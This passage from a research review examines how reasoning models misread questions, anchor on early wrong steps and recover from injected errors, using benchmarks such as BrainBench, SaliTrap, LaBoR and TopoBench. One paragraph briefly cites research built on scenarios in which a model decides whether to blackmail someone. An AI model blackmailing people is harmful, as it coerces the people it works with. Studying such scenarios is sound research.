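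The same format had the opposite effect on larger models. In Jo's pilot study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got the question right with these headings but never from the bare question. In Jo's follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the headings alone, but in only 0% and 30% of runs when they were placed inside two longer sets of instructions. So whether the Task heading leads to the right reading depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

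In one Qwen3-8B trace, the model treats the question as a matter of preference and compares walking speed, weather and effort. It mentions once that the car might already be parked near the car wash but never settles where the car is, and its visible answer is to walk. This is close to anchoring on a wrong first reading. It isn't a clear case of overriding, because the model never stated that the car had to be at the car wash.

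*Committed Before Reasoning* also looks for the answer in the model's activations, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model gave its recommendation, the oracle output "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, it output "walk" 17% of the time.

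The paper's tentative interpretation is that "walk" is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. If so, overriding helps here because the default is wrong. But the oracle didn't distinguish the runs that ended correctly from the rest, so it may have detected the topic of short trips instead of the model's leaning. Its answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even when its input included the start of the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

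### Reading the condition and giving it too little weight

A model may also weigh a decisive condition as only one consideration among several, which falls between missing the condition and overriding it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They asked about trips to a car wash, which require the car, and to a coffee shop, which don't.

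The models' preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve for both destinations, and the car wash moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If the models had treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would have made no difference to the car-wash answer. Six of the seven models still preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, was right at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

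The models gave these answers straight after the question, with no reasoning trace, so the answers show which way a model leans before it reasons. They suggest that the condition has some influence even on a model that answers "walk".

Models can also apply a condition that doesn't apply. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ in one fact, such as whether the object to collect is a couch or a lamp, and tested ten models on them with default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that passed every run of Opper AI's car-wash test, chose the option the condition called for in every trial where the condition applied, but also in 18% of trials where it didn't. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and about 96% and 10% for human raters. So caution may account for some of the models' correct answers to trick questions.

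### How newer models do on trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 questions that people should find easy, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions of the car-wash type, one of the two hardest kinds. One such question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired.

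Thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the car-wash type, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7, but these differences come from very few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300 for 100 questions, which implies three runs. With five questions in a category, GPT-5.4's gain is two answers out of 15 and Claude's loss is one.

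BrainBench scores only the final answer, so it can't separate misreading from overriding. Wu and colleagues can, at least roughly, because they also record whether the model raised the problem. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests built around an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each is full of numbers that invite calculation. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to carry on. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models tested:

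| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Never raised the problem | Recognised it and complied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.1 have similar pass rates but fail differently. When R1 failed, it usually never raised the problem with the request, whereas GLM-5.1 more often recognised the problem and carried on. A model that never raises the problem may still have learned the fact it needed, so it could have either misread the request or noticed the problem without mentioning it.

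The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong reasoning model fail. That selection may also affect the proportions of the two kinds of failure. Still, the table is good evidence that both kinds occur and that their mix varies widely between models.

### Questions that can't be answered

Some questions have no valid answer, and the correct reading is that information is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, created 990 such questions in four sets. Some are formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?". Others join the text of one school problem to the question from another, or remove a number that the solution needs. DeepSeek-R1, when asked only for the value of $a$, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

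R1 usually detected that something was wrong. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of its traces for doubt about whether the question could be answered. On 582 GSM8K problems with a number removed, 95.5% of R1's traces contained such doubt, which first appeared by the second step on average. But R1 declined to answer or requested the missing information in only 16.5% of cases. For S1.1-32B, a smaller reasoning model, the figures were 100% and 16.0%.

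The traces grew longer but got no closer to a refusal. R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on the incomplete problems and 1,226 on the complete versions. It also used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about ten times as often on the incomplete ones. It reread the question, guessed what the user had meant, and made assumptions that it then questioned. These re-checks mostly led it away from a suspicion that had been correct.

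The early suspicion is weaker evidence of a correct reading than these rates suggest. The rates cover only incomplete questions, so they don't show how often the models voice the same doubt about complete ones. A model that notices the missing information, assumes a plausible number and answers on that basis also doesn't count as declining, even if it tells the user about the assumption.

Non-reasoning models declined more often than R1 on these problems, with GPT-4o at 46.9% and Gemini 1.5 at 54.5%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, declined more often than either, at 55.7%, so long reasoning doesn't have to lead to this failure. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas, the model wrote longer responses to incomplete GSM8K problems and declined less often. This supports their view that models can learn this behavior from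 other models' traces. They suspect the behavior starts with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and doesn't limit length, but they didn't test that.

In the missing-premise traces, as in the rabbit puzzle, the correct reading appears early, but the model does not keep to it. The familiar template here is broader than any one puzzle. It is the assumption that a mathematics question has an answer and that the task is to find it.

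### Misread clues in failed traces

Plain misreading is also common, at least in smaller models. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,718 traces in which Qwen3-8B solved logic-grid puzzles, made 24 from four numbers, or planned a series of actions such as stacking blocks. A language model labelled what each step did, and a program built a tree of the results Qwen3-8B had established so far. The program could check each new step against the tree and flag, for example, a conclusion that those results didn't permit.

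In about three-quarters of the wrong answers, the path to the answer included at least one such conclusion. Many of the other paths contained a different flagged failure, but some contained none. Li, Wang and colleagues read the traces in this last group and found that the model had misread a clue or the starting position in about four-fifths of them. Every later step could then look sound because it followed correctly from the misreading.

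Misreadings were just as common in the wrong traces where the reasoning visibly broke down, so a misread clue doesn't seem to be what sets the apparently sound failures apart, and its frequency in them isn't strong evidence that misreading causes them. Qwen3-8B may misread some detail in most of the problems it fails, with only some of those misreadings affecting the answer. The comparison covers only wrong traces, so it doesn't show how often the model misreads a clue and still gets the answer right. Finding out what a misreading does to the answer takes an experiment that puts one into the trace.

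## Does a wrong start cause a wrong answer?

Traces that start wrong tend to reach a wrong answer. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured this on 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled 64 traces per question from each of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Distill-7B for short), a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They split each trace into steps at the word "Alternatively", so the first step is everything before that word first appears.

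Liao and colleagues scored each first step by forced-answer truncation, counting the step as correct if the answer given straight after it was right. They left out questions on which all 64 traces succeeded or all failed. For R1-Distill-7B, final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower after a wrong first step than after a right one. The correlation between a right first step and a right final answer was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. They take this as a sign that the first step steers the rest of the trace and that people have overestimated how well these models correct themselves.

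### How difficulty can produce the same correlation

A hard question makes a wrong first step more likely and also makes a wrong final answer more likely, so the two can go together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On easy ones its first step is right 90% of the time, and so is its final answer, independently of the first step. On hard ones both figures are 10%. With 100 traces of each kind, the expected counts are:

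| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step right, final answer right | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| First step right, final answer wrong | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| First step wrong, final answer right | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| First step wrong, final answer wrong | 1 | 81 | 82 |

In this example, repairing every wrong first step wouldn't change any final answers, even though overall final accuracy is 82% after a right first step and 18% after a wrong one. The correlation is 0.64, slightly higher than in the AIME data.

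Liao and colleagues partly deal with this by dividing the questions into three groups by how many of the 64 traces ended correctly. The gap was 43 points in the hardest group, where at most 33% of traces succeeded, and 33 points in the easiest, where more than 67% did.

Difficulty alone can't explain gaps that large. If the first step made no difference on any individual question, final accuracy after a right first step and after a wrong one would both be averages of the questions' success rates. In the hardest group those rates all lie between 0% and 33%, so the two averages could differ by at most 33 points, but the observed gap is 43 points. In the easiest group the observed gap is about the largest that difficulty alone could produce, and only an extreme mix of questions would produce it. So even on the same question, traces with a right first step probably finish better.

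A wrong answer that follows a wrong first step wasn't necessarily caused by it. A first step can run to thousands of tokens before the model writes "Alternatively", and by then it may contain a complete solution. In that case the final answer is right because the model has already solved the problem, which is little evidence of what effect a mistake would have had. A first step can also count as wrong without containing a mistake, because a model forced to answer at that point may give only an intermediate figure, as Wang and Zhu found.

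*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found little or no correlation between how far into a trace the first failed step occurs and whether the answer was right.

An experimenter can avoid the confound by changing the opening and keeping the question fixed. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) did this with the first word of the trace. On GSM8K, traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are longer on average than traces that begin with "To" or "First", possibly because models open differently on questions they find hard. But the difference remained when the researchers made the model start its trace for each question with each of the four words in turn, so the first word does affect the trace's length. A longer trace isn't necessarily a worse one, though.

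### Changing one number in a correct solution

Liao and colleagues also ran an intervention. They took correct solutions that a model had written up after its traces and removed the formatted final answer and any sentences that only repeated it. They then placed this text at the start of a new trace as the first step, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working. One geometry solution ends by adding 100 and 13, and the altered version gives the sum as 103 instead of 113.

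| Model | Accuracy, correct version | Accuracy, altered version | Tokens written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 and 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 and 8,087 |

The two versions differ only in that number, so the number caused the drop. The altered text also contained everything the model needed to find the error, which only required adding 100 and 13 again.

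It is a strange sort of wrong start, however. The text is a finished solution with a wrong last line, and a model may simply copy an answer it sees stated. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested for copying by varying the working and the final answer line of GSM8K solutions separately. Qwen3-8B's accuracy after reading each combination was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
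|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted working | 98.7% | 4.7% |

Corrupting the working made almost no difference when the answer line was correct. When the working was correct but the answer line was wrong, only about a third of the final answers were right. R1-Distill-7B did even worse in that condition, with at most 2% right. Qwen 2.5-32B, a larger model without reasoning training, got 94% right, so copying the answer line seems to decrease with model size, at least among the models that Garcia tested.

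Copying probably explains much of the drop in R1-Distill-7B, which wrote only about a thousand tokens after the altered solution. It explains less of the drop in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 34 points even though it wrote about 8,000 more tokens in both versions, which is plenty to rework a problem.

### Starting from a flawed first step

A fairer test uses mistakes from real traces. Liao and colleagues built one from competition mathematics and called it LaBoR, after the title of their paper. They had R1-Distill-7B write up to eight first steps for each of about 100 questions and kept the 667 that ended in "Alternatively". They removed every step from which the model could already give the right answer, which left 495. They then removed any step from which either R1-Distill-7B or a related 14-billion-parameter model went on to reach the right answer, which left 301. Finally, they picked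 one step per question, which left 53.

Eight open-weight reasoning models answered these questions with and without the flawed step at the start of the trace. With the flawed step, most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest accuracy at 47.2%, lost nothing. Two models that other developers had fine-tuned from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved more questions than the original without the flawed step, but with it they lost about 9.5 points each, compared with 3.7 for the original.

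These drops are much smaller than the 34- and 66-point drops that the altered answers caused. But no model solved more than about half of the questions to begin with, so a model that loses 11.4 points loses roughly a quarter or more of the questions it would otherwise have solved. The test had only 53 questions, though, so 11.4 points is about six questions and 3.7 points is two.

Keeping only steps that two models failed to recover from makes the set harder than a random sample of bad starts. But some of the steps may not be flawed at all, because the filter tests only whether the models reached the right answer, and a model can fail on a hard question after a good start.

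Liao and colleagues print two examples with the mistakes marked. One is about colouring the sides of a 2×2 grid of squares. Its first marked mistake is the claim that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true. The second is that the model considered an unnecessarily abstract way of describing the problem. The other example contains a real error, in which the model subtracts two lengths it should add.

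In the same paper, Liao and colleagues use first steps to reduce computation. They generated only the first 512 tokens of 64 traces, scored these openings with a reward model (a model trained to rate steps of mathematical reasoning), and completed the best 16. The full method completes all 64 traces and takes the most common answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy stayed within about a point of the full method for all four models, with about 70% less computation. Results were worse with openings of only 256 tokens.

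This shows that the opening carries some information about how a trace will end, even among traces for the same question. It doesn't show whether a bad opening causes a failure or only predicts it, though discarding a weak opening saves money either way.

### Whether an early error does more harm than a late one

If the start of a trace has a special influence, an error there should lead to a wrong answer more often than the same kind of error later. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, which isn't a reasoning model. An early error led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, a middle one in 27.4% and a late one in 22.5%.

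Part of this comes from how many steps remained after the error. Errors with one or two steps left led to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% for errors with nine or more left. When Jia and Mu compared only cases with three or four steps left, the steady decline disappeared, and errors in the middle led to wrong answers less often than early or late ones. The late errors in that comparison came disproportionately from long solutions to hard problems, so difficulty distorts this comparison too.

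The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the position of the changed number. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. On easy problems, the model could evidently get the answer without relying on the corrupted step.

The rates were lower for R1-Distill-7B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its rate was 16.8%, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. But Jia and Mu altered the solution that R1-Distill-7B writes after its trace, so the result is weak evidence about errors inside the trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested errors inside the trace, using problems that all nine of its reasoning models had originally solved. The models mostly recovered, though earlier insertions did more harm.

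### Wrong moves in grid puzzles

The most informative injection experiments use puzzles, because a program can identify exactly which moves are wrong. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 puzzles of six kinds at three levels of difficulty. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges, no bridges cross, and all the islands are connected. In Undead, the player places monsters on a grid with mirrors so that the number visible along each line of sight matches a clue. The best of nine models, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles.

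Maniparambil and colleagues first looked at which errors appear in failed traces. They collected 750 traces from DeepSeek V3.2 on five of the six kinds of puzzle and had GPT-5 mini give each trace up to three labels from a list of eleven. Premature commitment, in which the model adopts a provably wrong configuration and keeps it for at least three steps, applied to 32% of the 455 failed traces. Repeated reasoning, in which the model repeats nearly the same moves from the same position, applied to 33%. The most common label, at 76%, was explicitly giving up, which the researchers treat as a result of failure.

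They then injected four of these errors to see which lower accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 had to finish the puzzle from a partial solution containing about the first 15% of the correct moves. For premature commitment, they replaced those moves with a branch that went wrong at the first move and stopped before it obviously broke a rule. For repeated reasoning, they inserted two rounds of following a wrong path and backtracking. They also tested one illegal move (constraint forgetting) and small errors in the board drawing (state-tracking failure).

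| Error | Share of failed traces | Change on Bridges | Change on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Constraint forgetting | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| State-tracking failure | 18% | −7.8 (not significant) | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning | 33% | −4.0 (not significant) | −5.7 (not significant) |

Without an injected error, accuracy was 66.2% on Bridges and 44.7% on Undead. Premature commitment and repeated reasoning are about equally common in failed traces, but of the two, only premature commitment clearly lowered accuracy when injected. Constraint forgetting was rare but lowered accuracy on Undead as much as premature commitment did. An error's frequency in failed traces therefore doesn't reliably show how much it lowers accuracy, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only count error labels.

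The evidence that repetition is harmless is weaker than the evidence that a wrong branch is harmful. Both estimates for repetition are negative, and a random control of matched length significantly lowered accuracy on Undead, by 9.0 points, though it made almost no difference on Bridges.

Most of the drop in the premature-commitment result probably comes from the wrong branch. The injection removes some correct moves as well as adding wrong ones, so the model could do worse because it has lost a head start, but the head start didn't seem to help. On comparable puzzles with no moves supplied, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 74.0% of Bridges and 44.0% of Undead, at least about as many as with the correct moves supplied.

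Most of the damage was on the harder puzzles:

| Bridges | Correct start | Wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Hard | 32.0% | 8.0% |

The model solved as many easy puzzles from the wrong start as from a correct one. Across all the Bridges puzzles, it solved about two-thirds as many from the wrong start, so Maniparambil and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that it largely cannot detect a wrong path and change course. The result is consistent with a model that can back out of a wrong branch when there is little to search but often can't when there is more.

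Accuracy alone doesn't show why the model fails in the harder cases. It may keep the wrong moves after reaching a contradiction, which would be anchoring, or it may abandon them but run out of tokens before finding the right ones.

### Attempts to prevent premature commitment

Maniparambil and colleagues tried to reduce premature commitment by changing the prompt. In some versions they told DeepSeek V3.2 to plan, backtrack or check its work. In others they gave it worked examples, including examples of recovering from a bad move. The paper's main text mentions 11 conditions, but the full results list only 10, the original prompt and nine alternatives. None of the alternatives did significantly better than the original prompt, with which the model solved 60% of medium and hard Bridges puzzles. With the best alternative, a short example of recovery, it solved 61%.

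On the hard puzzles, most of the additions seemed to lower accuracy. It fell from 40% to 28% with a sentence telling the model to backtrack from dead ends, and to 24% with an instruction to correct its own solution. Each condition had only 50 hard puzzles, so the drops amount to six and eight puzzles, and the individual figures are rough. Still, the results give no sign that the model fails because it hasn't been told to reconsider.

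Tools helped a little more. In another test, a program tracked the board, rejected illegal moves, and reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed, but it didn't suggest moves or search for a solution. With the full set of tools, accuracy on hard Bridges rose from 40% to 50%, or five more puzzles out of 50. Accuracy also depended on the form of the information. When the model could make moves but saw the board only as a text drawing, accuracy fell to 26%. Adding a numerical summary of each island raised it to 42%.

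Rewriting the puzzle itself had a larger effect in some cases. Replacing the text drawing with rows of numbers raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Bridges by 17.3 points across all difficulty levels, but lowered it on Undead by 26.0 points. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the drawing, and that the model reasons fairly well once it has them. If so, some of the premature commitments in its natural traces may begin with a misreading of the board. The injections can't confirm this, because they supply the wrong moves directly and leave the puzzle unchanged.

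### What an injected error leaves out

An injected error is usually not one that the model would have made at that point, and a model may respond differently to unfamiliar text than to its own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of both kinds of text in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another trace had effects close to zero. When the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the same meaning, the effects were much larger. Injections may therefore understate the influence of a model's own early mistakes.

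Mathematics might be different. On problems from the MATH set, models carried on as if nothing had happened after 9% of the handwritten insertions and 32% of those they had generated themselves. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. It is therefore unclear which way the artificial errors bias the results on competition problems and puzzles. The flawed steps in LaBoR are at least natural for R1-Distill-7B, which wrote them, but the other models are given steps that a different model wrote.

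*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tested for a causal effect by deleting text from traces. It removed a branch that the model had tried and abandoned, then let the model continue eight times. The chance of a right answer rose by roughly 8–14%. Replacing the branch with a summary also helped, but less. This is good evidence that a model's failed attempts do harm, even after it has abandoned them. Because the model had already rejected these branches, the experiment doesn't measure what happens when it keeps one. Restart experiments, which discard the whole trace, come closer to measuring that.

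The tests also cover a narrow range of models. The altered-answer test used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the LaBoR test was unaffected. Size alone doesn't protect a model, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and lost 20 points on Bridges. But it is the only model that Maniparambil and colleagues injected errors into, and they used only two kinds of puzzle.

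None of these experiments inserts a wrong interpretation of the problem. The errors are a wrong number in the altered solutions and wrong moves in the puzzle branches, where the rules are still correct. The closest case is the real error in LaBoR, from a problem where a point D lies between E and C. The model repeats this condition correctly but misapplies it, calculating the distance from E to C as if E were between D and C.

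A wrong reading could be harder for a model to correct than a wrong move. A misplaced bridge eventually leaves some island with the wrong number of bridges, and the model can notice the contradiction. But if the model misreads the car-wash question, comparing walking with driving won't reveal the mistake, however long it continues. One could measure how much the reading affects the answer by injecting two versions of Jo's Task line, one about the car and one about the person.

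## How often do models catch and undo their own early mistakes?

In 2023, models were bad at finding and fixing their own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but the researchers had used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right.

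Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that re-check their work without being prompted. The number of mistakes this seems to catch depends a good deal on how one counts them.

### Most re-checks confirm the previous answer

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, ran a pilot study of Qwen3-32B and three smaller R1-Distill models on MATH-500. They used GPT-4.1 to label the steps in each trace and list the answers the model proposed along the way. Verification and revision were far more common than planning, deduction or reframing the problem. Over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct, and only a small fraction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

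MATH-500 is easy for current models, so many of those revisions probably started from a right answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) included harder problems, collecting 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the one before it. Over 90% of the later answers repeated the previous one, and for most models under 2% corrected an error. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

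These counts make self-correction look rarer than it is. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, corrects it, and then confirms the right answer nine times. Only one of the ten re-checks is a correction, but that one made the final answer right. The counts also begin at the first complete answer, so they leave out any mistakes the model fixed before then.

It is more informative to ask what share of wrong first answers the model later repairs. Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments gives a rough estimate. They trained a small model to detect the first proposed answer, stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at that point, and compared its accuracy with that of the full trace. Dividing the gain from the full trace by the share of wrong answers at the early stop gives the last column:

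| Problems | Right when stopped at first answer | Right with full trace | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

Qwen3-8B repaired about half of its few errors on the easiest set and roughly one in six on the harder sets. These figures are probably a little high, because the detector sometimes stops the model before it has a real answer. They are also net figures, meaning repairs minus the right answers that the model later changed to wrong ones.

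The models also proposed more answers per trace on easy problems than on hard ones, so they re-checked their work more when there was less to fix. This fits the earlier finding that "wait" and "but" remain common after the commitment boundary.

### Recognising a bad line of thought without escaping it

A model might fail to fix its mistakes because it can't recognise them. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and recovery separately, using mathematics, science and coding questions. They mainly tested five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

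The study used four kinds of unhelpful thought. An uninformative thought rambles without mentioning the problem. An irrelevant thought comes from a trace about another question, such as one on photosynthesis when the task is about polynomials. A misdirecting thought solves a slightly altered version of the question, and an incorrect thought works on the right question but reaches a wrong answer. One misdirecting example comes close to putting a misreading into the trace, because the user asks for $p(8)$ for a degree-5 polynomial $p$ and the thought works out $p(6)$ for a degree-3 polynomial.

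In the recognition test, the model read a question and a thought and judged whether the thought was useful. The larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but all the models did badly on incorrect thoughts. They were worse at spotting a wrong solution than at solving the same question.

In the recovery test, Yang and colleagues injected the thought into the model's own trace. Every model's average accuracy was over 70% without an injection, and every kind of injected thought lowered it. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts did the most harm. Injecting only the first tenth of a misdirecting thought did less damage, so models can often recover from a misreading if they haven't yet done much reasoning based on it.

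The gap between recognition and recovery is real, but the comparison favours recognition. For irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, the model was asked whether the thought had solved the given question or a different one, which made clear exactly what to look for. The recovery test gave no such hint. Full-length thoughts also usually end with an answer, which a model may simply copy, as Garcia found with altered solutions. Copying is less likely to explain why the short irrelevant thoughts also lowered accuracy, since they usually stop well before any answer.

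Larger models did worse when those short irrelevant thoughts were injected. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest's, and two other model families showed a similar trend. The larger models were more likely to continue in the style of the injected text. However, a model solving a polynomial problem would hardly ever start writing about photosynthesis by itself, so this result is weak evidence of how size affects recovery from ordinary mistakes.

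Yang and colleagues also read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its visible reply, and in five it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the wrong question. It re-examined its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but checked only its steps within the wrong problem and never compared that problem with the user's.

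Telling the models to look for mistakes and correct them made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the injected thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Even then, accuracy with those thoughts reached at most about half its normal level.

The models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered more easily, but their traces were about the right question. They may therefore have had sound work to return to, which a model does not have when its trace is entirely about another problem.

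### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely publicised study by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models fixate on early errors. The researchers gave the models puzzles of increasing size. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. Accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size.

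Shojaee and colleagues also checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its traces. On medium-sized puzzles, the model tended to consider wrong solutions before right ones. On the hardest puzzles, its traces contained no right solutions. The researchers write that the model "often fixates" on an early wrong one, but they don't report how often.

Critics objected mainly to the puzzles and the scoring. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet the study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long Tower of Hanoi solutions short to save space. Several models could handle 15 disks when asked for a program instead of a list of moves, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion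 of Thinking"*, added that small errors accumulate. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection about length does not apply to the failures at around eight disks, because the eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves and the first wrong move typically came at about the 40th. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to fail at about eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time. The River Crossing result holds up less well, because Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

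None of this shows that the models were anchored. An error rate of 0.3% per move would make about half of eight-disk attempts fail, even without fixation. A trace that contains only wrong solutions could also come from a model that keeps trying new ones. The report of fixation therefore describes one model and doesn't measure how often fixation happens.

### When a stronger model takes over

Models can also abandon a wrong line of reasoning quite often. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut off traces from open-weight Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They selected the cases where the model gave a wrong answer at the cut, and passed the partial trace to another model, usually a stronger one. The second model either answered at once or reasoned further first. The ranges below cover the different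 pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond:

| Second model's answer | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answering at once | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| Right, after more reasoning | 43–68% | 26–50% |
| Same wrong answer, answering at once | 28–51% | 50–66% |
| Same wrong answer, after more reasoning | 15–33% | 30–57% |

More reasoning clearly helped. After 20% of the trace, the best pair reached the right answer 68% of the time, even though the first model was getting these questions wrong. That is close to the highest accuracy any of the models achieved on the full set with its own traces, which was 73%. Results were similar on MMLU-Pro, a larger set of questions from many fields.

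The early recoveries may overstate how often the second model corrects a mistake. As Wang and Zhu's examples showed, an early forced answer may be wrong only because the working is unfinished, so the second model has no mistake to undo. The drop between the 20% and 80% cuts is also hard to interpret, because by the later cut the first model has already solved many of the easier questions, and those that remain are harder for any model. The main results don't include the second model's accuracy on the same questions from a fresh start, which is needed to separate the harm done by the partial trace from the difficulty of the questions.

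In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, stronger models recovered more often, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found with short irrelevant thoughts. Ballon and colleagues' partial traces are about the right question, so a model that is better at solving the question is more likely to find where the trace went wrong. Such traces are also closer to ordinary mistakes than irrelevant thoughts are. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well recover more often.

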